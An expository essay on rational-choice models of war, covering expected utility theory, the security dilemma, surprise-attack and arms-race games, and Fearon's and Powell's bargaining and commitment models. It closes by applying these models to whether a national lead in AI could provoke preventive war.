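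Bueno de Mesquita treats an expected gain as necessary but not sufficient for starting a war. According to Entropic Thoughts, war has a negative expected utility for 68 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of countries. Nearly a third of pairs therefore meet the necessary condition, but hardly any of them are at war at a given moment. The theory is much better suited to predicting which states won't attack than which will, although Bueno de Mesquita reports strong statistical support for it.

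His method of measuring attitudes to risk is weaker. According to O'Neill, the original theory spaces defeat, the status quo and victory equally along a line and calls a leader risk-averse if the status quo scores above the midpoint of the other two. The state in the example above would count as slightly risk-averse, since its score of 60 for the status quo is above the midpoint of 55. But the equal spacing is arbitrary. If an analyst split defeat into "losing badly", "losing" and "losing indecisively" and spaced all five outcomes equally, the same leader could be classed as risk-acceptant.

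A 1985 revision measures a state's caution by how little its policies expose it to attack. O'Neill objects that a state may be safe by luck, or because it chose the safe policy for other reasons.

### The opponent's reply

R. Harrison Wagner raised a more basic objection in *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (1984), his review of the book, arguing that Bueno de Mesquita's theory does not follow from the assumption that leaders maximise expected utility. He added that the version Bueno de Mesquita tested looks more like a different theory, which the book claims to have discredited.

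The formula differs most clearly from theory in treating escalation as a lottery that ends in victory or defeat. A real opponent responds to escalation by choosing whether to fight, negotiate or give in, based on its own payoffs.

Suppose that the state in the example has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 40 to it, less than the 60 it gets from the status quo, so by the test it should do nothing. But it could threaten its rival first. If the rival gives in, the state gets the full 100 without fighting. If the rival refuses, assume that the state has to fight. The threat is then worth making if the chance of the rival giving in is above one third, since 1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × 40 = 60. A state that would do worse in a war than under the status quo could therefore still have good reason to start a confrontation that might lead to war.

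Unlike the chance of rain for the café owners, that one-third chance depends on what the rival decides. If the rival has the same payoffs and the same even odds, giving in is worth 10 to it and fighting is worth 40, so it will fight. The threat then leaves the first state with 40 when it could have had 60. The rival would give in only if war cost it more than 45. To estimate how likely each reply is, the first state has to work through the rival's decision as well as its own. Bueno de Mesquita's theory partly does this by predicting that a defender who expects to lose heavily from war will yield. But a rival can also take account of what the first state expects it to do.

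In *A Critique of “A Critique of The War Trap”* (1984), Bueno de Mesquita defended the book against two other critics, Stephen Majeski and David Sylvan. He argued that the theory had given a better empirical understanding of conflict than any widely tested alternative. A good statistical record would be a reason to keep using the formula, but it wouldn't show whether the formula follows from its assumptions, which was Wagner's point.

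His later work partly met it. In *War and Reason*, Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman used game theory to study when disputes end in negotiation, capitulation, war or the status quo. In *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011), he describes decision-makers as choosing based on how they expect others to respond. In such a model, each state still compares the expected utilities of its options, but the probabilities depend partly on what its rival decides.

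## When both states are choosing

Once the rival's choice counts too, a state needs a payoff for each of the four combinations of choices. Let "strike" stand for whatever form of escalation a model uses, and "wait" for keeping the status quo. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | Q, the status quo | S, struck while waiting |
| **State strikes** | T, striking alone | P, both strike |

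T, S and P stand for temptation, sucker's payoff and punishment. Each payoff is already an average over the possible outcomes of war. The state in the earlier examples would value a strike with a five-in-nine chance of success at 45, so its T is 45. It would keep the status quo, worth 60, if its rival were certain not to strike, but it might strike if its rival could strike first.

### Three games from four payoffs

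The order of the payoffs determines which game the two states are in. The examples below assume that both have the same payoffs.

| Game | Payoffs, best first | Example | Equilibrium choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, Q, P, S | T = 80, Q = 60, P = 20, S = 0 | Both strike |
| Assurance game | Q, T, P, S | Q = 60, T = 45, P = 20, S = 0 | Both wait, or both strike |
| Chicken | T, Q, S, P | T = 80, Q = 60, S = 20, P = 0 | One strikes and the other waits |

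The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry, about two bank robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers to free either robber who confesses while the other stays silent. Each does better by confessing, so both confess and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Trust does not help states in this position, because each will strike whether it expects its rival to wait or to attack, in the first case for gain and in the second to protect itself.

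In an assurance game, peace is each side's first choice. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses Rousseau's stag hunt as an example. The hunters will all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one who doubts that the others will cooperate should chase a rabbit too. A hunter may have this doubt without questioning anyone's motives, simply from fear that another hunter has misunderstood the plan or distrusts a third.

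In Chicken, the worst outcome is for both states to strike, so a state that expects its rival to strike should back down. The café owners who couldn't afford a bad night were nearly in this position. Each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, but if both do stand firm, they get a war that neither wanted. Jervis points out that a valuable partnership can be exploited just as the fear of war can. Charles de Gaulle, for example, won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market.

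Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken as models of international politics in a 1971 paper, which Zagare (2018) calls seminal in *The Deterrence Project*. Snyder and Paul Diesing later tested several models against sixteen case studies, including the Yom Kippur alert of 1973. The same belief about a rival can call for opposite actions, depending on which game a government thinks it is in. With the payoffs above, a state in an assurance game should wait if it is confident enough that its rival will wait, while a state in Chicken should strike if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait.

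A change in one payoff can turn the prisoner's dilemma above into Chicken. This would happen if mutual war became so destructive that P fell from 20 to −10, making it worse than being struck while waiting. Each side would then have a reason to back down if it expected the other to attack, but also a reason to threaten an attack so that the other would back down.

Officials can also leave out a cell. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and recommended building. He never mentioned that neither might build. Without a value for that outcome, Q, it is impossible to tell an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma.

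### The confidence that peace requires

Let r be the probability that the rival will wait. Waiting is worth rQ + (1 − r)S to the state, and striking is worth rT + (1 − r)P. Waiting is better when

r(Q − T) > (1 − r)(P − S).

The left side is what the state loses by striking a rival that would have waited, weighted by the chance of that mistake. The right side is the weighted loss from waiting for a rival that strikes. In an assurance game both differences are positive, and solving for r gives the required confidence:

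r* = (P − S) / [(Q − T) + (P − S)].

With Q = 60, T = 45, P = 20 and S = 0, r* is 20/35, or about 0.57. A state that thinks its rival is as likely to wait as to strike should strike, because striking is worth 32.5 and waiting is worth 30. If both states think this way, each gets 20 instead of the 60 it would have had if both had waited, even though neither is greedy or has made a mistake in its reasoning.

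Jervis lists the changes that make cooperation more likely, and they are the ones that lower r*:

| Change to the example | r* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Being struck while waiting, S, is worth 10 | 0.40 |
| The status quo, Q, is worth 70 | 0.44 |
| Striking alone, T, is worth only 30 | 0.40 |
| Mutual war, P, is worth only 10 | 0.40 |
| Striking alone, T, is worth 65 | No confidence is high enough |

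In the last row the game is a prisoner's dilemma. More destructive weapons help in the fifth row, but they are certain to help only if they leave S unchanged. If new weapons reduce P from 20 to 0 and S from 0 to −40, war becomes worse in every form, yet r* rises to 0.73 because the penalty for being caught waiting doubles.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, which the model represents by a low S, drives states into conflict more than anything else. A state that can withstand an attack can wait to see what its rival does before it reacts. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could treat disturbances on the Continent calmly because it would still have time to stop an aggressor whose intentions had become clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

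The security dilemma arises when a state raises its own S by means that lower its rival's. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. The rival then needs more confidence before it can safely wait, and it may build up its own forces. Leaders who don't recognise the problem are likely to misread this reaction. If they assume that the rival knows they are peaceful, they will see its build-up as proof of aggression. Leaders can also mistake an aggressive state for one with limited aims. Jervis argues that British leaders did this with Hitler in the 1930s because they had the origins of the First World War in mind.

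The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when the same weapons serve for both. In 1914 the continental powers believed that whichever army moved first would gain a decisive advantage. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. War might still have broken out, but without the same pressure to move first. Because r* in the formula depends on what leaders believe about the payoffs, a false belief about weapons can lead them into a war they would not have started had they known the true payoffs.

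### Ellsberg's critical risk

The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg gave an early version of this test in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), which considers whether the United States or the Soviet Union would launch an all-out nuclear attack. Each can strike or wait. Ellsberg treats this as two separate decision problems rather than calling it a game, with each state's expectation that the other will strike expressed as a probability.

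Ellsberg assumes that a state which strikes gets the same payoff whether or not its rival was about to strike as well. In the notation used here, P equals T. Waiting is then better as long as the chance of being struck is below

(Q − T) / (Q − S),

which he calls the critical risk. With Q = 60, T = 45 and S = 0, it is 15/60, or 25 per cent. The required-confidence test tolerates a risk of up to 43 per cent with the same three numbers, because there P is only 20. A state in Ellsberg's version has more reason to strike when it is afraid, since getting in first always spares it the worst.

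A threat of retaliation may not be enough to deter an attack. Even if the Soviet Union would much rather have peace than start a war, it might strike on an ambiguous radar signal if its critical risk is low. Ellsberg therefore wanted American planners to raise the *Soviet* critical risk.

His example is a proposal to station missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground, so T would fall only slightly. Planners who looked only at T would still approve, because the extra missiles make a Soviet first strike a little less attractive. But if America fired the missiles first, they would do great damage, so the Soviet S would drop sharply. If T goes from 45 to 43 and S from 0 to −40, the critical risk falls from 25 per cent to 17. The Soviets would also see that an American first strike had become more rewarding, and might think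 one more likely.

Missiles on submarines, by contrast, reduce what the Soviets could gain by striking first, because they are hard to destroy, and they need not add much to an American surprise attack. If they cut T to 15 and left S unchanged, the critical risk would be 75 per cent. Ellsberg didn't claim he could measure these payoffs. He called his scheme at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and said that officials who rejected such frameworks as too simple often relied on cruder ones without noticing.

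### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Ellsberg's formula takes a state's fear of being struck as given, but the rival's decision depends on its own fear, which depends on what it thinks the first state fears. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asks whether these interacting fears can drive two rational players into a war. The fuller version in Schelling (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

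Schelling rejects giving each layer of suspicion a probability and combining them, because nothing connects the layers. The chance that the other person wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks one wants to shoot him, and so on are separate guesses, and the guessing stops only when time or patience runs out.

He starts instead with a single source of danger, a known chance that each side will attack when it shouldn't, through madness, accident or misunderstanding. In his example, peace is worth 1, striking alone 0.5, mutual attack 0 and being struck while waiting −0.5. Each side therefore needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other will wait before it chooses to wait itself. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, both still choose to wait, and the chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Mutual suspicion adds nothing to the 36 per cent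 risk created by mistakes. If one side's chance of a mistaken attack rises to 51 per cent, the other should strike in self-defence. The first side knows this and strikes too.

In this model, fear either makes no difference or makes war certain, rather than building up gradually. If both people can see that neither has enough reason to shoot, each can also see that the other has no fear that might lead them to shoot.

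The spiral does appear if people react to danger by becoming jumpy. The householder's fear makes him more likely to pull the trigger, the burglar sees this and becomes more nervous, and this in turn makes the householder more afraid. Schelling finds something similar in the warning systems of a state that never panics. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given system, an operator who demands less evidence of an attack will miss fewer bombers but raise more false alarms, and a false alarm may set off a real attack.

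A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will therefore usually make its warning system more sensitive. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then makes its own system more sensitive. Suppose each side would accept a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake if it had nothing to fear, and adds half of the chance it sees on the other side. Both chances rise from 2 to 3 to 3.5 per cent and level off at 4. If each side added all of the other's chance, both would keep rising. In either case, both states would be safer if they made their systems less sensitive together.

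An agreement to do so would be hard to enforce. The setting that matters is partly how long commanders would wait to be sure in an emergency, which no inspector can see. And if one side breaks the agreement, the result may be a war, when it would be too late for the other to seek a remedy. Schelling prefers changes that both sides can observe, such as limiting one's own capacity for surprise or improving the rival's warning system. He compares the two states to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. According to Jervis, some American analysts of the period used similar reasoning to argue that both sides would gain if the Soviets protected their missiles better.

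### How a few aggressive states can undo restraint

In Schelling's model without the warning systems, both sides know the payoffs and the chance of a mistake. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, drop that assumption and find a spiral that doesn't depend on nervousness or warning systems. Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds pays a cost c, and gains a small amount μ (mu) if its rival doesn't build. A state that doesn't build while its rival does loses d, which is more than any state's cost of building. Each state knows its own cost but not its rival's.

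Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that d is 12 and that μ is 0.5. A state with a cost below 0.5 builds whatever its rival does, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is of this kind. Every other state is in an assurance game. If q is the chance that the rival builds, a state should build when its cost is below

μ + q(d − μ) = 0.5 + 11.5q.

With q at 5 per cent, this limit is about 1.1, so a state with a cost of 1 should build too, purely in self-defence. That means 11 per cent of possible rivals will build, which raises the limit to 1.7. Repeating the calculation takes q to 17 per cent, then 25, 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100. Even a state with a cost of 9, which would hold back if it were just 26 per cent confident that its rival would too, ends up building. This is the only equilibrium, so an arms race is certain even though each state started out 95 per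 cent sure that its rival was not an aggressor.

Making aggressive states rarer doesn't prevent the spiral in this example, unless there are none at all, because enough states have intermediate costs to keep it going. Baliga and Sjöström show that the spiral reaches every state, however small μ is, if the share of states with a cost of c or less is at least c/d for every value of c. Here the share is c/10, which is always more than c/12. If 5 per cent of states had costs below 0.5 and almost all the others had costs between 8 and 10, the spiral would stop with the limit close to 1.1, because hardly any states have costs near that level. The spiral also requires each state to be uncertain about the other's cost. If one state's cost is public, restraint can usually survive as long as aggressive states are rare.

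Talking might seem useless here. Every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, so even an aggressor has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk works, although the messages bind nobody. Before choosing, each state calls itself a dove or a hawk:

- **Very tough states**, which have the lowest costs, say "dove" and then build.
- **Fairly tough states**, which have slightly higher costs, say "hawk". They build if the other side says "dove", but two hawks recognise each other as willing to hold back, and neither builds.
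- **Normal states**, which are nearly all the rest, say "dove" and build only if the other side says "hawk".

The fairly tough states give up some chance of peace because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. When they reveal that they are fairly tough, fear no longer spreads through them from the very tough states to the normal ones. A normal state that hears "dove" knows that its rival is either normal or very tough, and if very tough states are rare enough, it can risk not arming. The chance of an arms race then falls from certainty to almost zero.

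The drawback is that aggressors sometimes deceive peaceful states. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler accepted a limit on the German fleet that he didn't intend to respect. They suggest that the 1963 treaty banning some nuclear tests may have been an exchange between sincere doves. These cases illustrate the strategies but don't test the model, since a historian can label a leader sincere or insincere only after learning the outcome. The model also has other equilibria, including one in which everybody ignores the messages. Talk can't fix a faulty warning system or resolve a true prisoner's dilemma, which Baliga and Sjöström think is the more likely game when striking first brings a large advantage.

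### When repeated play secures peace

All these games end after one round, but real rivals face each other repeatedly. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a world government. Repeated games are one way to model this enforcement, because a state that strikes in one round may suffer for it in a later one.

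Take the prisoner's dilemma with T = 80, Q = 60, P = 20 and S = 0, and suppose that each state waits until the other strikes, then strikes in every later round. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the state is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Waiting for ever is worth Q/(1 − δ). Striking now brings T once and P in every round after that, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). The threat of punishment keeps the peace if

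δ ≥ (T − Q) / (T − P).

Here the minimum discount factor δ is 20/60, so peace can last if the next round counts at least a third as much as this one. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that states must also be able to tell cooperation from defection. If a state can strike for two rounds before its rival notices, δ² must be at least one third, so δ must be at least 0.58.

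Repetition makes peace possible but not certain, because striking in every round is still an equilibrium. Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is why Jervis treats the two in similar terms. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each state must choose between always striking and waiting until the other strikes. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones counting for less, mutual waiting is worth 60 to each state and mutual striking 20. A state that always strikes a rival willing to wait averages 26, and the rival averages 18. Waiting is therefore at least as good as striking if the state thinks the probability that its rival will wait is at least 2/36, or about 0.06. Even a state that expects its rival to strike can do better by waiting, because if the rival does strike, the state is worse off only in the first round.

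This works only if the victim is still able to punish. Suppose that a surprise strike has a probability w of being decisive. If it is, the attacker gets 80 in every later round and the victim gets 0. If it isn't, both get 20 from then on, as before. Assume too that neither side can win outright if both strike at once. The condition for peace becomes

δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − Q) / (T − P).

| Chance that a surprise strike is decisive | Required confidence when δ = 0.9 |
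|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.63 or more | No confidence is high enough |

If w is above two thirds, no amount of patience satisfies the condition. A patient state has even more reason to strike, because it puts a higher value on the long period of dominance that would follow.

A related problem arises when both states know which round is last. Neither state can punish a strike in that round, so both strike. Each then has nothing to lose by striking in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

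Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a state that cheats gains little at each step and loses the benefit of all the later ones. Two states can, for example, dismantle a few missiles at a time. He thinks wars between satisfied states would be much more common if international politics didn't usually proceed in small steps like these. But a surprise attack that would destroy one of the states can't be divided into steps.

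Governments may not agree on whether a round is decisive. Jervis describes how American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. Modellers of the race to AGI have a similar disagreement.

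## Why a peaceful status quo can fail when power is shifting

Real rivals can negotiate as well as strike or wait. Because war destroys things that both value, some settlement should leave each better off than fighting. The central puzzle about war, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is why rivals ever fight anyway.

### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and holding all of it is worth 1 to each. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of taking the whole territory. Whoever wins, A would suffer losses of 0.10 and B losses of 0.15, in the same units. A can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Any division that gives A a share between 0.50 and 0.75 is better for both than fighting.

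This interval is the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and the two costs are c_A and c_B, it runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the costs, so there is room for a deal as long as war costs either state anything. If A grows stronger, the range moves in A's favour but doesn't close. The costs are measured relative to the value of what is at stake, so two states quarrelling over a barren island have a wide range even if the war would be small.

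When states can bargain, a low value for the status quo does not imply war. Suppose A holds 0.40 of the territory and war is worth 0.50 to it. On the test for a single state, A should attack. But B would lose less by giving A another 0.10, or a little more, than by fighting, so A's threat should change the status quo without a war. This is why Fearon objects to theories, like Bueno de Mesquita's, in which states fight because they expect to gain from it. He argues that an expected gain explains why a state makes demands, but not why its opponent fails to meet them.

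The result assumes that neither state is risk-seeking, that the territory can be divided in any way, and that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two governments estimate it differently.

### Three reasons why bargaining fails

Fearon's first explanation is private information combined with a motive to bluff. A state knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival doesn't. If B has secret reasons to put its chance of winning at 0.7 instead of 0.4, it will want at least 0.55 of the territory. A still wants at least 0.50, so no division satisfies both.

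Bargaining can also break down when the two sides agree on each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose B's cost of war is either 0.05 or 0.15, and only B knows which. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.75, B accepts only if its cost is 0.15. Otherwise B fights, and A gets its expected war payoff of 0.50. The larger demand is better for A if A thinks the higher cost is more than 60 per cent likely. At 80 per cent, the larger demand has an expected value of 0.70 for A, so A rationally accepts a one-in-five chance of a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

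A would learn nothing from B's statement of its own cost, because B would claim the lower cost whether or not that was true, to keep A's demand as small as possible. Talk helped in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model because, unlike here, different kinds of state wanted different replies.

Fearon gives historical examples of both problems. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such talk as "some blustering". Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plans by explaining them. To convince its opponent, a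 state may have to do something that a less determined state wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its troops, and doing so can start the war.

Some stakes also seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and probably nobody considered having the candidates take turns. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually offer money, link one issue to another or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts.

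Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation for war. If A and B can't divide the territory, they could hold a lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of getting it. The lottery is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 from war, so both states prefer it. But whoever loses the lottery is left with nothing and would do better to fight, and neither state can bind itself in advance to accept the result.

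The remaining explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will have reason to break it. A large advantage in striking first can create one. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will attack unless it has at least 0.65 of the territory, while B will attack if A has more than 0.60. No division is safe, although both states would still prefer many divisions to war. Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been so extreme. Europe's leaders in 1914 exaggerated the benefits of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such an advantage more likely narrows the range of safe divisions, which makes bluffing more dangerous.

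Another commitment problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. According to Powell, Fearon showed that two states can avoid war even then if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when ceding one thing, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes the recipient much stronger.

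None of these explanations predicts when a war will start. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon accepts part of this criticism. States always have secrets and always lack a world government to enforce their agreements, so neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. The explanation has to come from things that vary, such as the cost of war and how fast power is shifting.

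### A rising state's promises

Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more than preemptive ones, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But a forecast that one state will grow stronger doesn't by itself explain such a war. The rising state doesn't want to fight while it is still weak, so it should offer its rival enough to prevent a war. A simple model shows when it can't offer enough.

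Let the prize be worth 1 in every period, and let δ again be the weight that a state gives to the next period. The declining state has a chance w₁ of winning a war now and a smaller chance w₂ of winning one in any later period. The winner keeps the prize for good. War costs the declining state a share k of the prize in every period from then on, so k is no longer the single payment it was in the earlier examples. Fighting now is worth

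(w₁ − k) / (1 − δ).

The most that the rising state can hand over today is the whole prize. It would like to promise large shares in later periods too, but once it is strong it will give only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is w₂ − k in each period. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(w₂ − k) / (1 − δ)

to the declining state. It fights if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives the condition for war:

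w₁ − δw₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + k).

Fearon derives the same condition for preventive war in different notation. If δ = 0.9, k = 0.2 and w₁ = 0.6, the right side is 0.12. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.55, the left side is 0.105 and peace holds. If it will fall to 0.50, the left side is 0.15 and the state attacks.

In both cases the rising state can offer everything there is today, but the declining state faces a different future. War is worth 4 to the declining state. Peace is worth up to 4.15 if the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.55, but at most 3.70 if it falls to 0.50. A government that compared war only with its present share would see no reason to fight in either case.

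Another way to look at it is to ask how much of today's prize the rising state would have to hand over to keep the peace:

| Declining state's later chance of winning | Share of today's prize needed to prevent war |
|---|---|
| 0.60 (no change) | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.53 | About 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 0.40 | 2.20 |

A state cannot receive more than the whole of what is in dispute, so the rising state would have to make up the difference later, when it will have no reason to.

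The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.50 in two steps, with one period at 0.55. The rising state then has to hand over 0.85 of the prize in the first period and 0.80 in the second, and it can do both. The two states therefore avoid the war that the same loss of power would cause if it came all at once, because they have time to adjust the division.

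The model also gives the rising state all the benefits of peace once it is strong. Powell allows for the opposite case, in which it takes only what it could secure by fighting and leaves everything else to the declining state. Let M_R and M_D be what the rising and declining states can each guarantee themselves by going to war, and let B be the total value of the prize over all periods. War is then unavoidable if

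δM_R(later) − M_R(now) > B − [M_R(now) + M_D(now)].

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states together save by not fighting. If the shift is larger than the surplus, no believable promise can make up for the shift.

Powell's condition is much harder to meet. With δ still at 0.9 and w₁ at 0.6, and with war destroying a fifth of the prize, war becomes unavoidable only if the declining state's chance of winning falls below 0.28. If the rising state takes all the benefits of peace, as in the simpler model, the limit is 0.53. A forecast of preventive war therefore depends heavily on how hard the rising state is likely to bargain when it is strong, and the military balance is weak evidence of that.

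Powell finds the same mechanism, a sudden shift in power, behind the other commitment problems. Power shifts suddenly when a state passes up the chance to strike first, which gives its rival that chance, or when it loses a vital mountain pass. He also uses the mechanism to explain wars that private information can't. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s because they were unsure what he wanted. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, they would have come to terms with him as they learned more. Instead, Britain fought once it became convinced that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede.

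In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because of the peace it would have to accept once it is weaker, not because it expects to be attacked later. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army, and a stronger Russia could have pursued its aims in the Balkans without invading anyone. Russia might have gained by promising not to pursue them at Austria's expense, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon claims only that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

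Peace can also fail without any shift in power because it costs too much to defend, so the value of the status quo, Q, has to include the cost of deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Powell formalizes this worry. If two very patient states spend 15 per cent of their combined resources on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy 10 per cent of those resources, at least one of them would rather fight.

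### How large a shift could AI cause?

The largest shift in power that anyone attributes to AI is a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They cite the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Hendrycks and colleagues, for the claim that a country that alone had very powerful AI might gain such an advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The country might use its AI to design new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks or run highly effective influence campaigns. In the model above, such an advantage would bring w₂ close to zero.

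Fearon disagrees, arguing in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. An attacker would need either a first strike that reliably destroyed the enemy's nuclear forces or a near-perfect defence against whatever survived. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. The defender can also respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, computers cut off from outside networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a country with a huge lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion.

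His argument is a strong reason to doubt that w₂ would fall to zero where a nuclear power's survival is at stake. It doesn't rule out a smaller shift, and his own model of preventive war doesn't require a threat to survival. A state that no one dares to invade could still lose trade, access to technology and influence over its neighbours. But nuclear weapons make k very large. If k is at least as large as w₁, fighting is worth nothing or less, and the declining state does better to accept even a poor peace. A nuclear power would therefore have little reason to start a preventive war unless it expected something worse than a loss of influence.

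It might believe that even if Fearon is right. Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, and Miles Brundage warns that a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel compelled to strike first. Governments may also see a company's work as a threat from its home state. Patell and Guest quote research that found Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American power.

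Evidence about the speed of AI progress is easier to find than evidence about its effect on military power. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), it reported that the best models could complete tasks of about an hour, and that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

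Suppose that progress has sped up since then and the length now grows tenfold in a year. A country six months behind would have models that could handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. That ratio would stay the same as long as both countries kept up the pace, so fast progress does not by itself shift power. Power shifts if the lead widens, as it could if better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, or if the leader crosses some military threshold first. Nobody has a reliable way to convert the length of a software task into a chance of winning a war.

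The pace of the shift matters for diplomacy. When power moved in two steps, the states kept the peace by changing the division between them. If negotiations take a year and capabilities grow tenfold in that time, negotiators could face a single jump instead of what might have been a gradual change.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

A rising state can try to reduce the shift in power. Fearon notes that it may gain by giving away some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. He sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let others gain some too. In AI, the equivalent would be to keep the rivals' capabilities roughly balanced.

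Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider the harder case in which the United States gains the advantage and promises not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. They call this strategy restraint and argue that it would benefit the United States by avoiding a very damaging preventive war. The United States could follow this strategy and still develop AI as fast as possible.

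They model the problem as a game with three stages. First, the United States learns whether its government is restrained or aggressive, which its rival can't observe, and sends a signal of restraint. Next, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. When the signal is a promise that carries a penalty m for breaking it, the payoffs are:

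| Outcome | Restrained United States | Aggressive United States | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | −c | −c | −c |
| The United States exploits its advantage | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |
| The United States holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An aggressive government gains V_D from domination, which does V_B of harm to its rival. V_B is greater than c, the cost of war. To see how the signals work, suppose c is 20, V_B is 100 and V_D is 300.

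Political scientists call a promise of this kind "tying hands". It prevents war if m is at least V_D, which is 300 here. Both kinds of government then make the promise, so the rival never finds out which kind it faces. The rival doesn't need to know, because even an aggressive government would lose by breaking the promise.

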